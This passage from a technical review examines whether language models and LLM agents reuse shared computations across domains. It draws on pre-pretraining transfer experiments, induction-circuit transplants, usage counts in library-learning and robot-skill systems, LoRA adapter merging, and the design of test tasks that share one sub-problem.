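Han and colleagues then ran the model on one task while setting another task's neurons to the values they would have on the corrupted input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were of the same type and 2.5 points when they were not. The contrast was strongest for language. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

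Arithmetic in digits and in words again used many of the same neurons, this time in much larger models than those of Kisako and colleagues. Overlap within a type was 5.4 times the overlap between types when counting the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times when counting the top 5%. Specialization seems to be concentrated in the few most important neurons, while many less important ones are used for several types. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that tasks look separate when compared by neuron but similar when compared by whole component.

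Tasks of the same type also have similar prompts. For example, seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use one template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues checked whether this similarity could explain the overlap. A measure of similarity in meaning recovered the four types much less accurately than the neurons did. When they controlled for similarity in meaning, they still found a link between type and overlap, but it was much weaker than with controls based on individual words. GPT-2, which failed at the reasoning tasks, showed little separation among the three types of reasoning, so the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern.

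These four types are abilities rather than subjects, so the result is not clustering by domain, such as cooking or software. It could include structural reuse. Math and code tasks shared more neurons than tasks of different types did, and some of the programs require arithmetic. One multiplies a number by 4 and adds 3, as a plain math expression might. Other code tasks only look up an item in a list. If the arithmetic neurons were active only in the programs that calculate, the model would be reusing arithmetic in code. If they were also active in the programs that look up items, the overlap would more likely come from a set of neurons for formal problems in general. The published averages combine the two kinds of program, so they don't show which explanation is right.

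## Transfer experiments: training on one domain and learning another

Circuit comparisons examine a model that has already learned both tasks. Researchers can also study the learning itself by training a model on one domain and checking whether it then learns another faster than a model not trained on the first.

The test is most informative when the two domains share no vocabulary. For example, a model might train on strings of meaningless brackets and then on English. If its modules only sorted inputs by words or subject, the brackets shouldn't help. If the model learns English faster after training on the brackets, something other than surface features has carried over. Researchers call this first stage pre-pretraining because it comes before the usual pretraining on text. It typically makes up a few percent of the training or less.

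A model trained on one domain may learn a second one faster at first because it reuses a computation that both need, or only because its weights are easier to train than random ones. Faster early learning therefore doesn't show reuse by itself.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages. In 1-Dyck, brackets of one type nest, as in ((())). In *k*-Dyck, brackets of several types nest, as in ([{}]). In *k*-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must close but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. In *ww*, the second half of each string repeats the first, as in 123123. The researchers expected the best warm-up language to have a hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and a rule that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. By their analysis, 1-Dyck and *k*-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions, and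 *k*-Shuffle Dyck also allows the crossing links that some sentences contain.

After the warm-up, models with 160 million parameters trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. The grammar test measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The retrieval test measured prediction error on passages in which a list of words appears twice. As controls, some models skipped the warm-up, and others warmed up on random strings or separate web text.

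| Warm-up | Error on web text | Grammar | Error on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| Web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Random binary strings | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| *k*-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| *ww* | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |

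Warming up on random strings made the models worse at predicting web text. Shuffle Dyck helped more than the same number of steps on real text. Hu and colleagues also generated strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as Shuffle Dyck but without its bracket rule. These strings all helped less than Shuffle Dyck, which suggests that the rule itself matters.

The researchers then tried Shuffle Dyck on a model with 1 billion parameters. After a warm-up on 30 million tokens of brackets, the model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same error as a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens without the warm-up, which is 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

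That result came from a single run, and the effect is not dependable. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in six European languages, using four bracket languages, two ways of splitting text into tokens, and three runs per setup. Of the 48 setups with their smallest models, the warm-up helped in all three runs in 20, hurt in all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 22. English benefited most consistently, with gains in all three runs in 7 of its 8 setups. The researchers had also expected Shuffle Dyck to help most with languages in which links between related words often cross, as its brackets do, but they found no stable relationship.

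### The pruning test

Hu and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that models reuse what they learn from brackets. After the warm-up on Shuffle Dyck, they used a pruning algorithm to select half of the attention heads that could still predict brackets well without the other half. They then trained the whole model on web text. To test for reuse, they kept only the selected heads, replaced the output of each of the others with its average, and measured how well the model handled English.

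The bracket heads did better on both prediction and grammar than random sets of the same size and than the half the algorithm rejected. They did worse than the complete model, so other heads also contribute to English.

This is good evidence that heads shaped by brackets remain important, but it doesn't show that they still do the same job. The warm-up may have given those heads useful starting weights, which English training then adapted to a different purpose. Or the heads may belong to a general core that would be important after any training. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to compare what the heads do in each domain, as Merullo and colleagues did for names and colors.

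Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, favor the view that models adapt old computations to new purposes. They trained a model with 8 million parameters on bracket languages, and its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) formed two clusters, one for opening and one for closing brackets. They then froze the rest of the model and trained new embeddings on simple English stories. English words did not divide this way, so the researchers saw no direct transfer of structure. They compare the frozen model to a reservoir computer, in which a fixed network performs many computations and training only determines how to use the helpful ones.

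The missing clusters are weak evidence against reuse, because English has no obvious classes of opening and closing words, and a mechanism for linking distant tokens could carry over without them. The prediction errors are more informative. With frozen bracket computations, the models' error on English was 2.4 to 2.8 nats, compared with 1.2 for a model trained entirely on English, so the computations learned from brackets were far from sufficient. The study doesn't include a frozen network with random weights, which would have shown whether the brackets contributed anything.

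### Grammar or retrieval?

Hu and colleagues attributed the gain to a bias toward grammar-like structure. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in much larger models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, using four mixtures of training text and up to 100 billion tokens. One of their five warm-up tasks was a control that used ordinary text from the training mixture.

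With Shuffle Dyck, average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The text control changed them by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points, so extra training steps can't explain most of the gain. The table shows how the four artificial tasks changed the results at 3 billion parameters, averaged over the four mixtures.

| Warm-up task | What the model has to do | Benchmarks | Grammar | Error on repeated lists |
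|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle Dyck | Close every open bracket | +1.3 points | +0.5 points | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct Core | Close brackets that carry extra markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | Predict how a grid changes under a fixed rule | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | Remove repeated symbols from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The automaton has no nested structure, but training on it helped about as much as training on brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the three helpful tasks all require the model to find a specific earlier position, such as an open bracket or a cell in the previous grid. Set only requires it to detect whether a symbol has appeared before. They conclude that the useful skill is long-range retrieval.

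A warm-up on Shuffle Dyck improved performance on repeated lists more reliably than it improved grammar. Across 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, it reduced the error on repeated lists every time. Seven of those reductions were larger than the variation between checkpoints, compared with only one of the gains in grammar. Hu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their experiment. Shuffle Dyck improved grammar by 0.8 percentage points, less than the spread of 1.1 points among models without a warm-up. It reduced the error on repeated lists by 0.096, about 32 times the spread of 0.003 among the same models.

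Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained some models for longer and made 14 comparisons between models with and without a warm-up. The warmed-up models had better benchmark scores in all 14, better retrieval in 10 and better grammar in 4. After 100 billion tokens of web text, the 3-billion-parameter model with a warm-up was 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks but 15.5 points behind on grammar and slightly behind on retrieval. Retrieval therefore explains the benchmark gains better than grammar does, but not completely. The team ran most setups only once.

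Transfer can be real even when researchers misidentify the shared structure. Matching brackets requires tracking nested structure and finding an earlier symbol, so an experiment with brackets alone can't show which of these helps with English. Adding the automaton separated the two, because it requires looking back but involves no nesting. The same problem would arise if training on recipes helped a model learn from installation guides. The model might have learned to order steps, or only to look back at a list.

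Even the retrieval explanation is uncertain. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining* that a warm-up on Set improved models' predictions of both English and code. The same task did a lot of harm in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study. The results may differ because Jiang and Shinnick's team used smaller models and Set sequences of at most 128 tokens. Still, the name of a warm-up task isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

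### Better starting weights as a rival explanation

Every warm-up changes the size and distribution of a network's weights, and networks are sensitive to both. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment in which a warm-up on cellular automata improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. They then reduced the standard deviation of the embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02 and changed nothing else. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made any difference.

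But better starting weights don't explain every gain. Stern and colleagues also tuned the starting weights separately for models with and without a warm-up. Warming up on either brackets or automata still helped when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when they had 1 billion. When they instead subtracted the warm-up's computing power from the budget for text, the warm-up never reduced the error on text.

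These findings are hard to reconcile with gains that last for 100 billion tokens. Stern and colleagues mainly measured prediction error, while Yamaguchi and colleagues relied on benchmarks, which can improve even when prediction error doesn't. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't try different starting weights for the models that had no warm-up, and better ones might have reduced the gap.

A more specific control is to randomly shuffle the weights within each layer after the warm-up. This preserves the weights' sizes but should destroy any computation the warm-up created, so any benefit that remains should come from the sizes. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, using transformers that mostly had two layers. Shuffling removed most of the benefit for adding numbers and for retrieving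 an item from a list. Part of the benefit survived for sorting and for predicting English, so the size of the weights explains some of the gain for English, the case that matters most here.

Jiang and colleagues also ruled out sharper attention as a simple explanation for the improvement. Warm-ups tend to make attention heads focus sharply on a few tokens, which might help with any task, but rewarding sharp attention directly did not produce the same improvement.

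### Which layers carry the benefit

Shinnick and colleagues also moved only some of the trained layers into a new model and gave the others random weights. After a warm-up on copying sequences, a model that kept only the attention layers reached 99.0% accuracy on the retrieval task, compared with 18.8% for a model that kept all the trained layers. The feed-forward networks had apparently learned something specific to copying that interfered with retrieval. For adding numbers written in reverse, the feed-forward networks accounted for more of the benefit.

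The researchers also combined parts of two models, using attention layers from one trained on Set and feed-forward networks from one trained on a cellular automaton. After further training on each task, the combined model scored 94% on retrieval, 80% on addition, 83% on reversed addition and 99% on sorting. The two original models, kept whole, scored 19% and 11% on retrieval.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar division in larger models, where attention layers provided more of the benefit for code and feed-forward networks provided more of it for English. This shows that useful structure can be located in parts that researchers can move separately, but the attention layers as a whole are far too large to identify with one sub-problem.

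### Transplanting a single circuit

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) identified a specific computation that transfers. They warmed up 127-million-parameter models on English, German, Turkish, Shuffle Dyck, or English with every word replaced by its part of speech. Before the main training on English, they replaced the tokenizer and reset the embeddings and output layer, so those two parts could not retain knowledge of particular tokens.

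After 10 million words of the main training, the best warm-ups on English, German and Turkish had reduced perplexity by 45%, 35% and 37%, respectively. Warming up on parts of speech had reduced it by 20%, and on Shuffle Dyck by 11%. Most of the benefit of natural language therefore did not come from knowledge of English.

The researchers traced it to an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns regardless of what the tokens mean. After "a b c a b", the circuit predicts "c". One attention head marks each token with the token before it, so "c" is marked as following "b". When "b" occurs again, an induction head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and copies it.

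To test whether this circuit was responsible, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of a model warmed up on English into a random one. They also did the reverse, giving the same parts of the warmed-up model new random weights. After 30 million words of the main training, they calculated how much of the full benefit each model had:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P_{\text{random}} - P_{\text{test}}}{P_{\text{random}} - P_{\text{warm}}}.$$

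Here $P_{\text{random}}$ is the perplexity of a model that started with random weights, $P_{\text{warm}}$ is that of the complete warmed-up model, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is that of the altered model.

| Parts changed | Share when copied into a random model | Share left when randomized in the warmed-up model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
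| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The circuit depends on the first layer, which supplies a constant signal that later heads use to find the previous token. With that layer in place, the six circuit heads added 65 percentage points, compared with 23 for six random heads from the same layers. This is the strongest control here because both sets of heads went through the same warm-up.

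Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the warmed-up model but none of its weights. The model with this circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the warmed-up model and 88.4 for a random start. The circuit therefore gave (88.4 − 70.5) / (88.4 − 70.9), or 102%, of the warm-up's benefit. Although the circuit is also a set of starting weights, it helps because of what it computes, so this result is the clearest evidence that a model can reuse a learned computation in a new domain.

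The circuit also stayed in place. Three runs from the same warmed-up model had induction heads in nearly the same positions, whereas three runs from the same random weights had no induction heads in common.

However, like the mover heads in Merullo and colleagues' study, the circuit could belong to a general core. The advantage also shrinks once a model without a warm-up develops its own induction heads, which happened between about 15 and 30 million words into training. After 300 million words, the English warm-up gave an advantage of less than 1%.

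The model trained on Shuffle Dyck, by contrast, formed no induction heads during the warm-up. Its advantage was smaller but lasted longer, at about 3% after 300 million words. An induction circuit is an obvious way to retrieve a repeated word, so this result complicates the claim that brackets help by teaching retrieval. Models may retrieve in other ways, but nobody has yet found the mechanism that carries over from Shuffle Dyck.

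### Stacks, queues and the order of training

A good control for the content of a warm-up changes one rule and keeps everything else the same. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. In their task, each example adds symbols to a stack and removes them, and the model must list what is left. Given "add A, add B, remove, add C", a stack removes the newest symbol, B, and leaves A and C. The control task uses a queue, which removes the oldest symbol, A, and leaves B and C.

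After the warm-up, the models trained on ordinary text and then on questions that require several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Warming up on the stack task raised the score on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points, although the models predicted text no better than before. Models that warmed up on the queue task did worse on these questions than models with no warm-up. Since the two tasks have identical inputs, neither the symbols nor the amount of practice can explain the difference between their results.

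The gains were also selective, appearing in questions where each step depends on the previous answer but not consistently in those that only require comparing or combining separate facts. On an artificial version of the task, random weights of the same size as the trained ones kept only part of the benefit. These results favor a learned computation over better starting weights as the explanation, but they don't identify the computation. It can't be only keeping track of a changing memory, because both tasks require that. The researchers didn't look for a circuit that the stack task shares with the questions.

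Stack training helped most before training on text, less in the middle of it, and not at all afterwards. If it simply added a useful module, we might expect it to help somewhat at any point. Doing it first may instead change how the model learns from text, so that it acquires some abilities faster.

Models can also lose the skill they practiced. Stern and colleagues found that error on brackets, automata and code began to rise as soon as training on ordinary text started. This doesn't rule out reuse, since a model might forget how to complete a string of brackets but keep a head that finds earlier symbols. But structural reuse requires that the finished model can do both tasks. When the researchers made warm-up data 5% of every training batch, models kept improving on that data, though their predictions of ordinary text did not clearly improve. These models would be better suited to ablation,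 because removing a candidate module could show whether both skills depend on it.

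## Usage records: whether libraries of functions, lemmas and skills are reused

Some AI systems keep their modules outside the neural network, as Python functions, proved lemmas or written instructions. A language model writes each module, saves it in a library and can call it in later tasks. This approach is called library learning. Because each module is named text, researchers can search the system's later work for it and count how often it recurs, rather than infer reuse from learning speed as they must in transfer experiments.

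### How a library grows

LEGO-Prover turns informal mathematical proofs into Isabelle, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Two processes, the prover and the evolver, run at the same time and share a database. The prover breaks an informal proof into steps and requests lemmas that might help. It also retrieves similar lemmas from the library and adds them to the prompt of a language model, which writes a formal proof for Isabelle to check. The evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas, rewrites old ones to make them more useful, and adds the lemmas it proves to the library.

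TroVE answers math questions by writing short Python programs. For each question, the model writes 15 programs. Five don't use the library of helper functions, five define a new function that the system can add to the library, and five use a function already in it. The system then returns the most common answer.

The developers of both systems reported higher accuracy than comparable systems without a library, and attributed the gain to reusable tools.

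### Use and reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether this was the reason. They counted a lemma as reused *n* times if it appeared in *n* + 1 solutions, so the first use didn't count.

LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas over four runs. In the records of its 495 successful proofs, the prover's prompts included 1,233 lemmas, and only one of them appeared word for word in two proofs. Counting lemmas whose names recur, even if their text differs, gives six, each reused once. TroVE had 15 functions after 3,201 questions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for square numbers (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice).

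LEGO-Prover may have failed to reuse lemmas because it could not use them at all, or because the lemmas were too specific to help in more than one proof. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested these explanations in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by rerunning LEGO-Prover with other language models. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a retrieved lemma's name, so the model could use lemmas. But no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof, and only one lemma's name did, in a faulty step that the system later replaced.

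The prover could also use a lemma as a model for a similar one. To detect this, the researchers measured the share of a lemma's words that appear in a proof in the same order, even with other words in between. If seven words of a ten-word lemma appear this way, the score is 0.7. Lemmas the prover had retrieved were more likely than other lemmas to have high scores in one proof, but no more likely to have high scores in two. This suggests that the prover adapted lemmas for single problems and rarely adapted the same one again.

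Counting reuse across domains requires a stricter rule. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) describes a system that builds robot benchmarks. The paper counts a skill as reused only if the system needs it for at least two benchmarks, and it counts repeated calls within one run as a single use. Otherwise, a skill that ran five times because it kept failing would look heavily reused.

### What raised the scores

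If reuse was so rare, something else must have improved accuracy. In the 2024 study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own library, so problems could not share lemmas. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. They also stopped TroVE from using its library but still let it write 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

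They suspected that LEGO-Prover benefited from retrying failed lemmas, and TroVE from taking a majority vote over many programs. Later work points to a simpler explanation, that the systems with libraries used more computing power. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) let a version without a library write 15 programs per question, as TroVE does. Its accuracy was 24%, compared with the 12% that TroVE's developers had reported for it. TroVE itself reached 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it chose its final answer, and the remaining difference was not significant.

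A LEGO-Prover attempt costs about 6 times as much as an attempt by a simpler system without a library, or 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems each system solves when both make the same number of attempts, and when LEGO-Prover makes fewer so that total costs match.

| Language model | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
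|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a fifth of the test | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the test | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole test | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |

At equal cost, the library gave no clear advantage with any of these models.

Language models may still be able to build a useful library despite these results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the math questions were too varied, and that standard Python packages already contained most of what the questions had in common, so they call for test problems built from a known library.

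### Robot skills that recur

Newer models, working on tasks that have more in common, do reuse what they store. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to control robots in 330 simulated tasks. After each task, the system saved useful code and written notes for later tasks. On the first half of RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills 660 times over three runs.

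RoboLab uses a different physics simulator and different robot commands from the earlier tasks, so these records also show which skills were useful in a new setting. Twelve skills from the earlier simulator appeared in 52% of Opus 5's RoboLab programs, and 14 appeared in 42% of Kimi K3's. These skills controlled the arm's movements or grip, but solutions to whole tasks did not carry over. Opus 5 wrote one skill for gripping the rim of a bowl too wide for the gripper, and 66 later programs imported it.

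This is clearly reuse under the definition of *n* + 1 uses, but it is far from reuse across unrelated domains, because in both simulators similar robot arms pick up and move household objects.

An import doesn't show that the skill helped, so Wang and colleagues also ran every model without a library, for the same amount of time per task. The library raised the success rate by an average of 12.0 percentage points where a model succeeded on 30% to 80% of attempts without it, but by only 3.0 points below that range and 0.9 points above it. The gains were small at both ends because weak models saved few skills worth reusing and strong models already succeeded on most attempts.

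The best evidence that a library's content matters comes from exchanging libraries between models. On RoboLab, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with Kimi K3's and 60.6% with Opus 5's. Its own library mostly held recipes for locating particular objects, and the model kept reusing measurements that didn't fit the new scenes. Reuse can lower a score as well as raise it. In one run, Opus 5 saved a faulty test for whether it had placed an object correctly. The test later returned success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

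A library can also help without many imports. DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 18 points on one set of tasks, the most of any model, but only 34% of its programs there imported library code. The model might have learned from the notes instead, though programs containing the most text copied from the notes did worse than those containing none.

### Carrying a library to another benchmark

*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, November 2026) compared transfer within a robot benchmark with transfer between benchmarks. In their system, one language model controls the robot, and another studies the attempts and writes a library of callable skills and short notes. The researchers combined what the system learned from ten tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark into one library, then tested it on tasks not used in training.

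A model wrote two versions of each library. For one, it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and for the other it was also given the code that decides what counts as success. The control used an empty library with the same robot tasks and controlling model.

| New tasks | Source of the library | Empty library | Learned from success alone | Learned with the scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
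| RoboDojo | RoboDojo | 65 of 200 | 80 | 71 |
| LIBERO-PRO | RoboDojo | 45 of 60 | 48 | 46 |
| RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | 22 of 100 | 24 | 24 |
| RoboCasa365 | Other RoboCasa365 tasks | 22 of 100 | 33 | 29 |

The libraries helped on new tasks in the benchmark they came from but made almost no difference elsewhere. On LIBERO-PRO, results varied more between two halves of the same test than between libraries.

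Usage records help explain the lack of transfer. None of the 200 attempts at RoboCasa365 tasks with a library learned from RoboDojo used a skill from that library. With a library learned from RoboCasa365 itself, 158 of 200 attempts did. Most of the RoboCasa365 tasks involve opening doors, turning knobs or reaching into racks, and the robot has to move its base. The system had learned none of this from the RoboDojo tasks. The lack of transfer is not evidence of duplicated structure, because the two sets of tasks did not share the sub-problems that made them hard.

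In RoboDojo, the library learned from success alone added 15 successes, but only 5% of attempts, or about 10, called one of its skills. Skill calls therefore can't account for the whole gain. The notes probably account for much of it, since they are always in the prompt. A count of skill calls misses this kind of reuse. For example, one note is an instruction to open the gripper fully on every move with an empty hand. The share of such moves with a fully open gripper rose from 35% to 91%, and successes on a task that requires picking up a thin disc rose from 14 to 19 out of 20.

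### Skills for office work, law and medicine

Outside robotics, a model may benefit as much from remembering its earlier work as from keeping a library of skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models sequences of 100 tasks in each of five domains, including law, finance and healthcare. In three of the domains, it compared two models under three conditions: starting afresh on every task, keeping earlier work and feedback in view, and keeping these in view while also maintaining a library of written skills. The average scores work out at 0.47, 0.57 and 0.57 out of 1, so adding the library did not raise the average. It did help with some tasks that require a fixed procedure or an exact output format.

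With an empty library as the only control, the whole gain would have wrongly appeared to come from the library. Each domain also had its own sequence of tasks, so the study doesn't test whether a skill learned in law is useful in finance.

In *LAGO* (2026), an agent took 79% to 86% of its routines from a library instead of creating new ones. The paper notes that this measures how often the agent retrieved routines, not how useful they were, since any stored prompt might have helped as much.

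A skill can also get little use because the model doesn't recognize when it applies. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave models one relevant skill among up to 29 irrelevant ones. With larger libraries, the model called no skill at all in most failed runs, rather than choosing the wrong one. As in Ostapenko and colleagues' experiment with routers, a good module doesn't help if the system fails to select it.

### Libraries of adapters

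Adapters are closer to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because they consist of learned weights and not text. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the model's original weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two small tables:

$$W' = W + sBA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, the adapter contains 131,072, or 0.8% of that. People have published thousands of such adapters, and researchers can merge several by adding their products $BA$ with adjustable weights. The networks in Schug and colleagues' theory combine modules in a similar way, except that the adapters were trained separately.

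In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether they help with 62 other tasks. They used 100 examples of each task to choose 30 adapters and set their weights. As a control, they also trained a new adapter on the same 100 examples, since anyone who has those examples could do that instead.

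| What they added to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| 30 public adapters | 65.2% |
| A new adapter for the task | 65.7% |
| The new adapter and 30 public ones | 67.5% |
| The new adapter and 30 with random weights | 67.2% |

A new adapter alone did slightly better than the public adapters, which had seemed very useful compared with the original model. Adding public adapters to the new one improved it further, but adding random weights helped almost as much, so most of the extra gain can't come from knowledge in the public adapters. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging keeps the model from overfitting the 100 examples.

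They then replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on the other 61 tasks, and these worked better than random weights. The advantage shrank as they left out the most helpful adapters and almost disappeared once they left out the top 20. Reuse did occur, but apparently only between closely related tasks.

Two adapters may fail to combine even if together they contain everything a task needs. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where each person lives. They then asked where someone's spouse lives, which requires using both facts in sequence. Accuracy stayed below 10% unless they included a third adapter trained directly on the combined question. They also proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, adding two such adapters mixes the two answers instead of feeding the first into the second. This fits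 Kong and colleagues' condition that training must include an example of each connection.

### Stored functions and learned subnetworks

A library records what a language model saves and calls, not how the model computes. If a model wrote a new test for prime numbers in each of ten programs, the library would show no reuse, even though the same circuit might have produced all ten tests. A model might also call one stored function in both cooking and software tasks but use separate internal mechanisms to recognize when each task needs it. Neither LEGO-Prover's unused lemmas nor SEAR's widely used grasping skills are therefore evidence of whether experts duplicate or share structure.

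A stored function also does the same computation every time it runs, so counting calls is enough to establish that two programs share it. Counting how often a router selects an expert isn't enough to establish that two tasks share a computation. Adapters are more like experts than stored functions are, but people decide what each adapter trains on. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model train together with the router, so the model could develop shared modules even where separately trained adapters fail to combine.

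## Building test tasks that share one sub-problem and little else

In ordinary text, tasks that share a sub-problem usually also share words, a layout or an answer format. Researchers who write their own tasks can separate the sub-problem from these surface features. They should make tasks within a domain look alike but require different computations, and change the wording, layout and answer format when they reuse a sub-problem and its computation in another domain.

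### From a first draft to a crossed design

The four cooking and software tasks form a crossed design, which combines every domain with every sub-problem. A first draft of the two cooking tasks might be:

> Rest the dough before rolling it. Roll the dough before adding the topping. Cook the sauce before adding the topping. Does the topping come last?

> Three cakes need 300, 250 and 400 grams of flour. Is a 900-gram bag enough?

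The software tasks could follow the same pattern. But a system could tell the ordering tasks from the adding tasks without solving either kind, because only the ordering tasks contain "before" and only the adding tasks contain numbers. A leak is any surface feature that reveals which sub-problem a task contains.

It is safer to generate every prompt from one abstract specification, which consists of a list of items, a quantity for each, the item each one depends on, and a limit on the total. Here is one specification written out for both domains:

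> Use 500 grams for the glaze, once the syrup is ready. Use 450 grams for the filling, once the crust is ready. Use 150 grams for the syrup, at any time. Use 200 grams for the crust, once the glaze is ready. The sugar bag holds 900 grams.

> driver [57 GB] requires cache; server [48 GB] requires parser; cache [12 GB] requires none; parser [21 GB] requires driver; disk = 100 GB

The cook has to make the syrup, glaze, crust and filling in that order, and the engineer has to install the cache, driver, parser and server in that order. In both lists, the first two quantities add up to more than the limit. A question before the passage determines which sub-problem the model has to solve.

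| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking: order | Taken in order of readiness, which part is third? | crust |
| Cooking: add | Measured out from the top, which part runs short? | filling |
| Software: order | Name the package at position 3 of the installation. | parser |
| Software: add | Name the package that overflows during a sequential copy. | server |

A full test would need thousands of specifications, with longer lists and the answers spread evenly over the positions.

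Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, built a similar set of materials. They used 18 types of reasoning, including multi-step arithmetic and putting items in order, with three examples of each in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. A program generated all six forms from one specification. In the five models they tested, the form affected the hidden states much more than the type of reasoning did. But each text states its conclusion, so a model can process it without working anything out.

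Their results also show a risk in the passages above. When the researchers replaced a model's hidden state for a mathematical text with the one for its English version, 65% to 73% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. For Python code, only 16% to 22% did. The software passage here looks like code and the cooking passage is prose, so a model might fail to share modules because of the layout rather than the domain. Half the recipes should therefore use the bracketed layout, and half the software passages should be prose.

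### Repairing the leaks

The word "before" occurs three times in the draft ordering task and never in the adding task, so a system could use it to tell the tasks apart. Replacing it with "once" would create the same problem, so the adding task should include prerequisites too. For example, "Three cakes need 300, 250 and 400 grams" becomes "Use 450 grams for the filling, once the crust is ready." Each question still has to indicate the sub-problem, so researchers should word it in many ways and save some wordings for the test.

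Numbers need the same treatment. For example, "Roll the dough before adding the topping" becomes "Use 200 grams for the crust, once the glaze is ready," so the model has to ignore the quantity when asked about order.

Putting the question first also makes the model process identical words for two different purposes. A language model reads from left to right, so a question placed last couldn't affect how it processes the passage. If the token "crust" goes to different experts after the two cooking questions, the word itself can't be the reason.

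The answers should also have the same format. If one task asks for the steps in order and the other asks how much sugar the parts need, the model writes a list in one case and a number in the other, and activity in its last layers may differ for that reason alone. The tasks can instead ask "Which part is third?" and "Which part runs short?", so that both answers are the name of one item from the passage.

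The draft tasks avoid this difference by asking yes/no questions, but that can make two domains appear to share a sub-problem when they share only an answer format. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran into this problem in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave a small language model 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state word always occurred eight times, so the model couldn't answer by counting words. They then removed eight attention heads that they had chosen using only strings of symbols and a yes/no question. Accuracy on the reports fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads matter for both tasks, but Li and colleagues can't tell whether they weigh evidence or help to write "yes" or "no".

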